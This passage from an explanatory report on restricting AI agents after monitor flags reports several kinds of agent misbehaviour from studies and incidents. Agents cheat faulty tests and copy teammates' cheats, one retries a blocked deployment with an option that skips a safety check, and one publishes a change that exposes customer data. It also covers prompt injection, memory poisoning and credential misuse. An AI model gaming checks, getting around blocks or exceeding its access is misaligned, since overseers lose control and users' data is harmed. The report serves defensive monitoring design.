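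But many of OpenAI's jobs shared one credential for the software store, so the credential alone couldn't identify which agent had used it. OpenAI also wasn't running its reasoning monitors on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that comparison favors the current system because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the same incident.

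Entra can record one agent's sign-ins in different logs. Sign-ins under the agent's own identity appear in one log, and sign-ins through a human-style account that the agent uses for email and meetings appear in another. An investigator who checks only one log could easily clear an agent whose misbehavior was recorded in the other.

### Who investigates, and how many flags they can handle

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between a sponsor, a businessperson who knows what the agent is for, and an owner, who handles its technical settings. Microsoft expects sponsors to help judge whether suspicious behavior was in fact normal.

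A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). This is sensible because stopping an agent on suspicion is usually easier to reverse than releasing a dangerous one. But Microsoft requires every agent identity to have a sponsor and makes owners optional. If an agent has no owner, its sponsor has to find an administrator to turn it back on, and that administrator may know nothing about the agent's work.

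The number of flags is a bigger problem. Suppose a company runs 50 harmless agents overnight, each of which would take 500 actions, and the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as Anthropic's did in March. If the first flag stops an agent until someone investigates, each agent has a $0.996^{500}$, or about 13%, chance of finishing, so about 43 of the 50 would be stopped by morning. Investigating them at half an hour each would take more than 21 hours, and all the flags would be false alarms.

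After a few mornings with a backlog like this, reviewers would probably start lifting restrictions without investigating. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved most dangerous commands even without such a backlog. A company therefore has to reserve investigations for serious flags, such as an attempt to use someone else's credentials, and use a less laborious release condition for the rest.

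Software can do some of the sorting. OpenAI describes a system that starts with detectors that need little computing power and passes suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which can alert people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fewer cases reach a person, but the company then depends on the automated investigators to pass on the right ones.

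### What happens if nobody answers

Any rule that requires waiting for a person needs a default for when that person doesn't respond. Britain's system for reporting suspected money laundering sets one, because banks can't hold customers' payments indefinitely.

A firm that suspects a payment involves criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for a defense against money laundering charges before going ahead. If the NCA doesn't reply within seven working days, the firm gets the defense automatically (Cooper and Omozusi, 2025).

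If the NCA refuses, a moratorium of 31 calendar days begins. During that time, investigators can seek court orders to freeze the property, according to the law firm Reed Smith. When the moratorium ends, the firm that made the request can proceed unless a court has stepped in. The Crown Court must approve any extension, according to Willkie, another law firm.

For example, a firm that asked on Monday, June 1, 2026 would have had to wait until Wednesday, June 10 for the NCA's silence to count as consent. If the NCA had refused on that last day, the moratorium would have run through July 10.

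The firm has deadlines too. If the NCA asks for more information, the firm may have only two working days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the NCA closes the case and the firm has to submit a new request. Both sides have a reason to be quick, because whichever one fails to answer bears the consequences.

Treating silence as consent is less dangerous when the request is narrow. The NCA rejects open-ended requests and expects details such as a known amount on a specific date, so its silence can't approve whatever the firm decides to do next. If a company used the same default for an agent, silence should grant only one named permission for one task. Even then, an attacker could trigger so many flags that reviewers missed their deadlines, and each missed deadline would grant a permission.

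OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that when one of the company's own tests triggers an alert of the most severe kind, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is a false positive. If they are still unsure by then, they must pause it even without proof that the agent did anything wrong.

OpenAI's alert process has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour even if everyone met their targets. On July 11, the credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 26 minutes after a Hugging Face server first exposed its secrets. Second, in August, OpenAI was still building the software that would end a test if nobody answered the page. Restricting the agent as soon as the alert is raised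 and investigating afterward would be safer.

The 30-minute limit applies to stopping work, and OpenAI gives no deadline for deciding whether to restart it. After the break-in, OpenAI paused its most capable models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. Work could resume only with monitoring, review and suitable limits on network access. OpenAI paused one category of training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August while the company gathered more evidence about the models' behavior. It also promised clearer rules about who can approve a restart.

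Some of this work resumed before OpenAI published its explanation, because stronger isolation reduced the harm an agent could do, whatever its motives. A company could likewise give a restricted agent limited access once it is contained, and withhold the original permissions until someone has explained what caused the flag.

### An investigation of the overnight job

Nobody is available to investigate at 22:00, so the agent keeps editing and testing code without access to credentials or outside services. An engineer arrives at 08:00, reads the record backward from the blocked search and looks at each file the agent had opened. The engineer also checks why the login failed, whether any token reached the agent's working memory, and whether other runs opened the same files. If this takes an hour, the agent gets its access back at 09:00, three hours after the deadline.

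The engineer could use the hour to learn what needs fixing. If the engineer finds a planted instruction, the company can remove it and protect every other agent that would have read it. If the agent's reasoning shows that it thought the tokens belonged to the project, clearer project instructions may prevent the same mistake. If the engineer finds only an expired login, the agent was probably overeager, and the company can renew the login while continuing to block the search. But the engineer can't rule out from one run that the model is reckless in general, and would have to compare the run with others or test copies of the agent.

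The company could pay someone to be on call. Under OpenAI's rule, an engineer paged at 22:00 would have until 22:30 to show that the flag was a false alarm. The engineer might find a planted instruction within ten minutes, and the agent could then restart from a point before it read the file, with more than seven hours left. If the record were unclear, the engineer would have to pause the agent, which would also stop the harmless editing and testing.

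A British-style default would release the project's login at, say, 04:00 if nobody had objected by then. The agent would then have two hours to finish, but nobody would have read its working memory.

Whichever default the company chooses, it has to save the record of the run, including the agent's working memory. If the run ends at 06:00 and the software discards that memory, the engineer who arrives at 08:00 may find a flag and a list of commands but be unable to tell why the agent sought the tokens.

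## The case for never lifting it within the same run

Under this rule, the restriction lasts until the run ends, no matter how well the agent behaves or who vouches for it. The argument for such a strict rule is that some facts about a run can't be undone.

If the overnight agent had read another team's access token before the monitor stopped it, the token would still be in its working memory. A waiting period, a clean record, a fresh login or an investigation would not remove it. A planted instruction would also remain, and it could influence anything the agent did for the rest of the run.

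A restriction based on facts like these requires an accurate record of what the agent has read and done, but nobody has to judge the agent's motives.

### How labels spread

Information-flow control is a way to keep that record. Software labels data, copies the labels to any data derived from it, and checks them before each action. Microsoft released its version for agents, FIDES, as an experimental feature in May 2026.

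Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project. The agent can read reports and project files, change those files, and post public comments. An attacker submits a report that looks normal but ends with an instruction to open `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords, and post its contents as a comment.

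1. Each piece of data gets two labels. It is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or private. Anyone can file a report on this project, so the report is untrusted and public. The password file is trusted and private.
2. The labels spread. When the agent reads something, its working memory takes on the stricter label from each pair, and so does everything it writes afterward.
3. The software checks the labels before each action. In this example, it stops the agent from changing project files when its memory is untrusted, and from posting public comments when its memory is private.

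| What the agent has read | Label on its memory | What the software blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user's request | Trusted, public | Nothing |
| The malicious report | Untrusted, public | Changing project files |
| The report and the password file | Untrusted, private | Changing project files and posting public comments |

The agent may fall for the trick and open the password file, but it can't post the passwords.

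If $c$ is the label on the agent's memory and $\ell$ is the label on the new data, the memory's label becomes

$$c' = c \sqcup \ell$$

where $\sqcup$ means "take the stricter of each pair". The label can stay the same or get stricter, but it can't relax. Reading a hundred trusted files after the malicious report makes no difference. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that no amount of further reading clears a block of this kind. Chitan had to add a latch to a risk score, but here the latch follows from how labels combine.

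Only a trusted step can remove a label. For example, a maintainer could check that the report contains nothing suspicious and vouch for it. The agent can't be trusted to do this, because a hijacked agent would vouch for the text that hijacked it.

The method depends on someone applying the right labels. Microsoft's release treats data as trusted and public if the developer forgot to label its source.

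### Keeping untrusted text out of memory

An agent can avoid the restriction by never reading the untrusted text. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, which stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the agent only the name. The agent can still forward email 1 to a colleague. If it needs a summary, a separate model with no tools reads the email and writes one, which FIDES stores under another name.

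Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further by having one model write a complete program for the task from the user's request before anything reads the outside data. A separate model processes that data while the program runs. The data can affect which of the planned branches the program takes, but can't add a new action. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL also marks outputs from untrusted sources, so its policies can block some unsafe uses of them.

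This protection works well in tests, but it makes agents less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested teams of agents built on five models. Planted instructions succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of that improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, the rate was only 1.5% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though stronger attacks might have succeeded more often. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

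Performance falls further when an agent has to use a screen, because the program must be written in advance to handle every pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports keeping at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) report the latest results for Microsoft's approach in *FLOWSH*, which extends it to the command line. A short command can start programs that read dozens of files, so their software watches what each command opens. They tested it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on office tasks such as managing email, and assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read a planted instruction. With nobody available to approve exceptions, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks, while all 51 attacks succeeded in a setup that allowed every action.

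In the same setting, the agent completed 30 of 51 harmless runs with FLOWSH and 48 of 51 without restrictions. The failures were concentrated in one kind of task:

| Data the task needed | Runs completed with nobody to approve exceptions |
|---|---|
| Trusted only | 18 of 18 |
| Untrusted, all public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted, some private | 6 of 27 |

An agent that handles only secrets or only text from strangers can do most of its work under labels that last the whole run, but one that needs both usually can't finish alone. With a perfect approver, the number of tasks finished rose from 6 of 27 to 21, though a real approver would make mistakes.

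### What SafetyDrift measured

A record that never relaxes can also help predict trouble. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent's situation in three parts:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has read, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- tool escalation, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, on a four-level scale from reading only to using the network
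- reversibility, whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

After each action, the record changes as follows:

$$(d, t, r) \rightarrow (\max(d, d'),\ \max(t, t'),\ r')$$

Primed symbols describe the latest action. Data exposure and tool escalation can never fall, but reversibility can change in either direction. Twelve rules then convert the record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

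Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. Reading customers' emails raises the risk level to "mild," and saving them in a working file doesn't change it. If the agent then sends a summary through an outside email service, the level rises to "violated." That level is absorbing, meaning an agent can't leave it, because nobody can unsend an email.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces, the step-by-step records of its runs. The results depended heavily on the kind of task:

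| Kind of task | Traces with a violation | Estimated chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67%, depending on the risk level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% from any level |
| Fixing code | 2 of 67 | Below 5% from any level |

The 100% partly reflects how the rules define a violation. The software can detect that an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, but not what the email contained. Sending the email would still count as a violation if the agent had removed every customer's name. The record also omits the order of events. An agent that fetched a public web page, read a sensitive file and then permanently deleted a scratch file would meet the definition, although no private data had left the company.

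Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows largely from the design of their model, which has no state for finishing the task. The only permanent state is "violated", and an agent can reach it from every other state, so an agent that runs forever must end up there.

In the model, an agent at the critical level has a 7% chance of committing a violation at each step and otherwise stays at that level. About 44% of such agents would commit a violation within eight steps, roughly the average length of a trace, and 99.9% would within a hundred. If they also had a 14% chance of finishing at each step, only a third would ever commit one, since $0.07/(0.07+0.14) = 1/3$. In the data, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation, and Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop.

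They also built a monitor that raises an alarm when the estimated chance of a violation gets too high. On 72 test traces, it caught 94.7% of those with violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

But a much simpler rule would probably have done as well. The monitor caught 36 of 38 traces with violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe ones. The test set was a fifth of the data, with about the same mix of tasks and outcomes, so it should have contained 20 communication traces and 20 data-handling traces. Of those 40, 36 should have had violations and 4 should have been safe. Flagging only those 40 traces would give the same results, so the test doesn't show that the three-part record works better than knowing only the type of task.

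### Suspicion can fall, but harm adds up

Designers can more easily judge the case for a permanent restriction if they separate their belief about the agent, such as the probability that it will misbehave again, from the harm already done, including any secret the agent has exposed.

Suppose an agent emails 400 customer records to the wrong company. An hour later, an engineer finds that someone had typed the wrong address into the project's instructions. The engineer now has little reason to distrust the agent, but the company still has the records.

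Good conduct can improve a belief, because it is evidence about what the agent will do next. It can't reduce the harm from what the agent has already done. If $h_t$ is the harm from the latest action, the total is

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + h_t, \qquad h_t \ge 0$$

A clean action adds zero. It never subtracts anything.

A restriction can make sense even when everyone has behaved well and nobody suspects the agent. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers Alex's email. It reads a preview of the quarterly sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's, so only Alex may read a reply based on both. The software won't send that reply to Marco without approval.

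If a risk score that fades is the only safeguard, an agent can misbehave repeatedly as long as it leaves enough time between incidents. Some limits should therefore be totals that never reset. An agent limited to 100 customer records an hour could export 800 between 22:00 and 06:00, while a limit of 200 for the whole job would stop it at 200, however long it took. The same applies to money spent, files deleted and messages sent to strangers.

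Kravchenko and colleagues' design includes a log of completed actions from which entries are never removed. A company could use such a log to allow a refund only if none has gone out yet. After the first refund, the agent can't do anything to make a second one allowed, although someone with the right authority can grant an exception. All of the agent's sub-tasks share the log, so the agent can't reset the limit by splitting up the work.

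A total should fall only when someone has reversed the harm, not because the agent has behaved well since. If a bank recovers a payment, the company can reasonably subtract it from the amount spent. If an administrator revokes a stolen token, the copy in the agent's memory becomes useless.

### When a long run can no longer do anything

The obvious objection is that a long run will end up fully restricted, a problem researchers call label creep. An agent that works for eight hours will probably read something private and something untrusted, and labels that can only get stricter will then block much of what it tries to do.

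Microsoft acknowledges that in FIDES, once an untrusted report enters the agent's memory, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. *AgentKernel* (2026) calls labeling a whole session "unusable" because one excerpt from the web affects everything the agent remembers, so it labels each memory separately. This is much more practical, but an attacker who disguises the source of a text may get it too lenient a label.

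Dividing the work among several agents also helps. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of 5 to 20 agents and found that labels spread less in larger teams. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the team's size, and no arrangement stopped the spread completely. They conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels.

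One way is to have a person vouch for the data. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an email that lists ten tasks. If the user vouches for the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, the user has to approve each one. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, an agent that could ask the user to vouch for data and take the rules into account when planning needed about 19 human decisions across a set of tasks instead of 37. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

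This shortcut carries a risk, because a user who overlooks a planted instruction in the email loses ten later chances to catch it. Kolluri and colleagues don't offer the same shortcut for secrets. They ask the user to approve each disclosure, because whether private information can acceptably be shared depends on who will receive it.

Approving one action doesn't have to remove any labels. In FLOWSH, a user can approve a blocked change to a file, and the changed file still carries the stricter label. This is usually the safer default, because the user has agreed to the change but hasn't vouched for everything that influenced it.

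Isolated sub-tasks are another way to address label creep. In APPA, the main agent can start a temporary copy of itself to read a suspicious document. The copy picks up the document's labels and can return only an answer from a fixed list, such as "bug" or "not a bug", so the main agent's memory stays clean. Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test runs.

A hijacked copy can still return the wrong answer from the list, and discarding the copy doesn't undo anything it did in the outside world. Labels can also get lost between agents. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, which used three agents each running CaMeL, one agent read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent passed a summary to a messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details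 to the attacker. In their larger test, sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the attack success rate to zero.

The simplest answer is to end the run and start a new one, whose working memory contains neither the secret nor the hostile text. Files from the old run can still contain both, so FLOWSH stores labels with the files and reapplies a file's labels when a later run opens it.

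### A permanent restriction on the overnight job

In the original example, the monitor blocked the search before it ran, so no token reached the agent's memory. The flag is a reason for suspicion, which good evidence could still remove. The case for a permanent restriction depends more on what the agent had read before 22:00.

Suppose the agent had opened a stranger's bug report as well as the company's private code. Under a policy like FLOWSH's, it could keep editing the project folder, but it couldn't contact any outside service that isn't allowed to see the code. It couldn't download a public software package, because the request could carry private code out of the company. Whether it could finish by 06:00 would depend on how much of the job needs the network.

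If one run does the whole job and stays restricted until it ends, the work will miss the deadline. To avoid this, the company's software could save the edited files, end the run at 22:05 and start another with normal permissions and almost eight hours left. Nobody would have to wake up, and the agent would be back at work sooner than after a one-hour hold.

That speed is also a weakness, because if software can restart the agent without limit, a "permanent" restriction may last only five minutes. The new run will probably meet the same login error and may search for tokens too. The company could therefore allow two blocked searches across all of the job's runs. After the second, the job would wait for the engineer at 08:00.

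If the agent had managed to read a token, a restart wouldn't be enough. The new run's context wouldn't contain the token, but a copy could remain in a log or a saved file. A person or an authorized program should revoke the token before the new run starts.

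## Does one risky action predict another, and by which agent?

A flag predicts another risky action if the cause of the first one is still present, and it predicts one by a different agent only if that agent shares the cause. A restart could put the overnight agent back to work at 22:05, but it helps only if the new run doesn't look for tokens too.

### What carries the risk forward

Four things could carry the risk beyond 22:00:

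1. The run's memory. The agent may hold a false belief or a planted instruction that a new run wouldn't have.
2. The task's setup. Every run of the job will meet the same failed login and read the same files.
3. The model with its instructions. A model that usually stops at an obstacle may push on if its instructions tell it to finish at all costs.
4. The model itself. Every copy has the same weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves.

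Each of the four causes of dangerous actions relies on a different mix of these, so each calls for a different release condition:

| Cause | What carries the risk | Who else may do the same | What should end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | An obstacle, plus a model and instructions that favor pushing on | Other runs that meet a similar obstacle | A fresh authorization for one named action, or new instructions for handling the obstacle |
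| Honest mistake | A false belief, and whatever misled the agent | New runs of the same task | A correction from someone who knows the system |
| Injected instructions | The planted text, wherever a copy remains | Any agent that reads it | Nothing within the same run; someone must find the text before a new run starts |
| Misalignment | The model's weights | Every copy of the model | An investigation across many runs, then a better model or stronger containment |

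A restriction of fixed length makes sense only when the cause of the risky action will go away by itself, as a login outage will. If the agent behaves well when it meets the same obstacle again under supervision, that is useful evidence about whether it is overeager.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the cause at 22:00. Studies of repeated runs can at least suggest where to look.

### Running the same task again

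In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks, each with a planted hazard. In one task, a software package's documentation told the agent to upload configuration data before using the package. Programs then checked for actual harm, such as a fake secret arriving at an outside server.

Each agent did each task four times, starting fresh every time. The published counts of harmful runs are enough to work out how well one run predicts another of the same task:

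| Model | Harmful runs overall | Chance of harm if another run was harmful | Chance of harm if another run was clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 83% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 17% | 74% | 5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 29% | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 52% | 92% | 9% |

The same model usually reacted the same way to the same trap, and memory can't explain this because the runs shared none. If Opus 4.8 caused harm on one task, it would probably cause harm again in a fresh run of that task, but its chance of causing harm on an unrelated task would still be about 19%.

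This suggests that a restart is unlikely to fix the problem, and that the restriction should attach to the task as well as the run. The pattern is probably weaker in ordinary work, though, because Feng and colleagues put a hazard in every agent's path. Ordinary work contains fewer hazards that lead a model to take a risky action nearly every time.

A single safe run can also be misleading. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 110 ordinary office requests that left room for harm. For example, an agent had to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the subject on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%.

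DeepSeek V4 Pro was safe in all five attempts on 9.1% of tasks and in at least one attempt on 51.8%, so on about 43% of tasks it was safe in some attempts and unsafe in others. These percentages are approximate because an AI judge graded the attempts, and in a check it agreed with the majority of human reviewers 90% of the time.

Agents also repeat routine behavior. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The order in which agents used their tools scored 0.87 for consistency across runs, where 1 means identical, and the inputs they gave those tools scored 0.69. Both scores fell when the request was ambiguous. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

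The software around a model can affect how often an agent causes harm as much as the model does. In Feng and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once on 28% of tasks when it ran in a simple program called Mini-SWE-agent, and on 77% in OpenAI's Codex. It did equally well in both programs on harmless versions of the tasks. Codex's instructions tell the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and Mini-SWE-agent's include nothing similar.

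In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognized that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited its instructions to work autonomously and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, the same model stopped. The two programs differ in their tools and settings as well as their instructions, and GPT-5.6-Sol did about equally badly in both, so the instructions are only part of the explanation. But if the instructions lead an agent to cross a boundary, rewriting them will help more than making the agent wait.

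### Trying again after a block

An agent may repeat a blocked action because it doesn't know why the action was blocked. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models on customer service tasks with software that blocked any action that broke the written rules. When the agents received only a notice that the action hadn't been carried out, they made 983 blocked attempts at 620 different actions, or about 1.6 per action. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, they made 719 blocked attempts at 526 actions, or about 1.4 per action.

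For one small model, the explanation reduced the average number of attempts from 1.9 to 1.4. A monitor should therefore give a reason, and it shouldn't count two identical attempts as independent evidence against the agent.

A changed attempt is more worrying than a repeated one. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. It had identified what was blocking it, which an agent that repeats the same command may not have done. Whenever Anthropic blocks an action, it now tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to get around the block.

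Some agents do stop at the first refusal. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), Claude Code agents were asked to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. They could still log in, and in some tests their instructions included a claim that the server's owner had approved the check. The agents stopped anyway, because they gave the server's own notice more weight. The stakes were low, so an agent with a deadline might behave differently.

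### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway, or stop and report the fault.

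Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's submissions. Software marked a submission as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared to come from a teammate.

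Many agents still cheated after a teammate's cheat was rejected. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. That is well above the 7% for agents working alone, although the two figures come from different experiments.

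The rejected cheat still showed the other agents a method that worked. A company that flags an agent should remove that agent's attempt from any record other agents can read, and keep a copy for investigators. This seems sensible, but Vaid hasn't tested whether it stops the cheat from spreading.

The effect was much weaker when agents lost the original conversation. Within one conversation, as described earlier, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after an accepted cheat and 32% of the time after an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is good evidence for ending the run, since most of the influence seems to have come from the conversation itself.

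Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Nothing in these networks marked a cheat as accepted, which may be why the cheating didn't carry over.

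An early warning can limit the spread of cheating. When an unlabeled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. But once the software had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. So a company that flags one agent should warn the others immediately, before anything marks the flagged work as successful.

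These results may not apply to other agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem whose tests no honest program could pass. Some agents may also have read the rules as permission to cheat. Telling agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the tests led 30 of 68 to cheat alone.

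The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes similar behavior in a less controlled setting, where a team of agents was trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found it could redefine symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true, and it saved the trick in its memory for future runs. A shared library automatically published every accepted proof, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

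Contagion is easy to overestimate in cases like this. Agents may misbehave together simply because they have the same model and the same impossible task. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents in one such case probably found a shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. In most of Vaid's experiments, by contrast, Vaid decided what each agent would see.

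### Memory that outlasts the run

Ending a run clears its working memory, but many agents also save notes for later runs. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five systems for storing these notes on 155 sequences of sessions. In all five, an agent could pick up a hostile instruction in one session and act on it in another, although the effects varied a lot between systems. *MemSecBench* (2026) found no combination of agent software and model that resisted attacks through memory.

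A false memory planted in an AI assistant can stay inactive until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to make assistants save false memories about their users. Once an assistant retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. An agent might therefore go a week without a risky action only because nothing had triggered the false memory.

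Adding more harmless notes doesn't reliably protect an agent from planted ones. In *MemPoison* (2026), planted notes had less effect as the memory grew from 50 records to 500, but the measured rate of corrupted behavior was still 39% to 44%. The agents also got worse at ordinary tasks, probably because useful notes became harder to find too.

Deleting the bad note may not be enough either, because the agent may have written other notes based on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents that save skills for reuse. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the agents' lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

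If the overnight agent had read a planted instruction, the company should therefore restore the agent's saved notes from a copy made before it opened the file. This would lose some useful notes, but someone could review those later and put them back.

Files that an agent leaves behind can also link its violations to those of the next agent. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent start a task and a second agent, with an empty working memory, continue from the same files. Cases in which both agents broke the rules were four times as common as they would be if the two agents' violations were independent.

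That may be because some tasks were more likely to lead both agents into violations, not because the first agent's files made the second more dangerous. On average, the files made the second agent safer. It caused harm in 11.5% of these handovers, compared with 17.8% when it started the tasks from scratch. But a violation by the first agent still indicated a higher risk of one by the second.

### Forgetting the restriction

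An agent can lose a restriction, just as it can lose a planted instruction. A restriction that exists only in the conversation can disappear during compaction, when the software summarizes earlier messages.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measures how often agents drop rules from their summaries. The agents began with three rules against cheating, and the software included an explicit instruction to preserve constraints in the summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 never dropped all three, and dropped about half a rule per summary on average.

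In a separate sample of 44 sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the features users asked for, but 36.8% of the instructions about what the agent should leave alone. Agents may treat these instructions as minor details because they don't describe any work to do. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost instruction isn't recovered.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never went beyond their limits when they had the full conversation or a summary that preserved those limits, but they did so 87% of the time when the summary omitted them. The tests used situations chosen because agents often failed in them, so the rate would be lower in ordinary work. *Governance Decay* (2026) adds that an attacker can steer compaction so that the summary leaves out a real rule.

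The software should therefore store the elevated-risk state outside the conversation and check it before every action, so that the restriction still applies even if it is no longer in the agent's context.

### What remains of probation

Courts use probation to punish people, deter them from new offenses, help them reform and protect the public, among other things. Some of these purposes make more sense than others for AI agents.

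Punishing an agent makes little sense, because the people who need its work lose out. Deterrence is also doubtful. *RATION* argues that agents "are not themselves deterred by real-world consequences", whereas a person may avoid a new offense for fear of prison. An agent may still react to a message about penalties. The audit line in Vaid's experiment reduced cheating, but it also withdrew the acceptance, and either part could explain the change. A warning in the agent's working memory also stops having an effect once it drops out of that memory.

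Deterrence can work on the people around the agent. An owner who knows that a blocked search will delay the job has a reason to give clearer instructions and renew expiring logins.

An agent can become safer after a risky action, but only if someone corrects its instructions, cleans its memory or replaces its model. A hold alone won't make it safer, because the model's weights don't change during the hold.

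Of the reasons for restricting people, protecting the public applies best to AI agents. An agent without access to a database can't delete it, whatever its motives. Supervision also remains a useful source of information, more so than with people, because software can record every action. A restriction on an agent is therefore easiest to justify while it prevents harm and someone is using the time to find or fix the cause.

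### New identities, copies and updates

An agent can change identity more easily than a person on probation, because it can get a new account in minutes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) uses game theory to analyze a similar problem in online communities where anyone with a bad reputation can return under a new name.

If a community lets people change names freely and fully trusts newcomers, a cheat can exploit somebody, change names and start again. The community therefore has to distrust newcomers somewhat until they earn a good record, so honest newcomers suffer for other people's cheating. Friedman and Resnick suggest reducing this burden with identities that each person can obtain only once.

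The same reasoning limits how long any restriction on an agent identity really lasts. If $T$ is the length of the restriction and $s$ is the time a new identity needs to reach the same permissions, the effective length is

$$T_{\text{effective}} = \min(T, s)$$

If someone can create a new agent with full permissions in five minutes, they can get around a 24-hour hold in five minutes. The person who does this may be an honest owner trying to meet a 06:00 deadline.

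Unlike an online community, a company controls who can create agents, so it doesn't have to distrust every new one. It can attach the restriction to the job, so that a replacement agent inherits it. This also prevents each copy of an agent from getting its own allowance, such as the two blocked searches suggested earlier.

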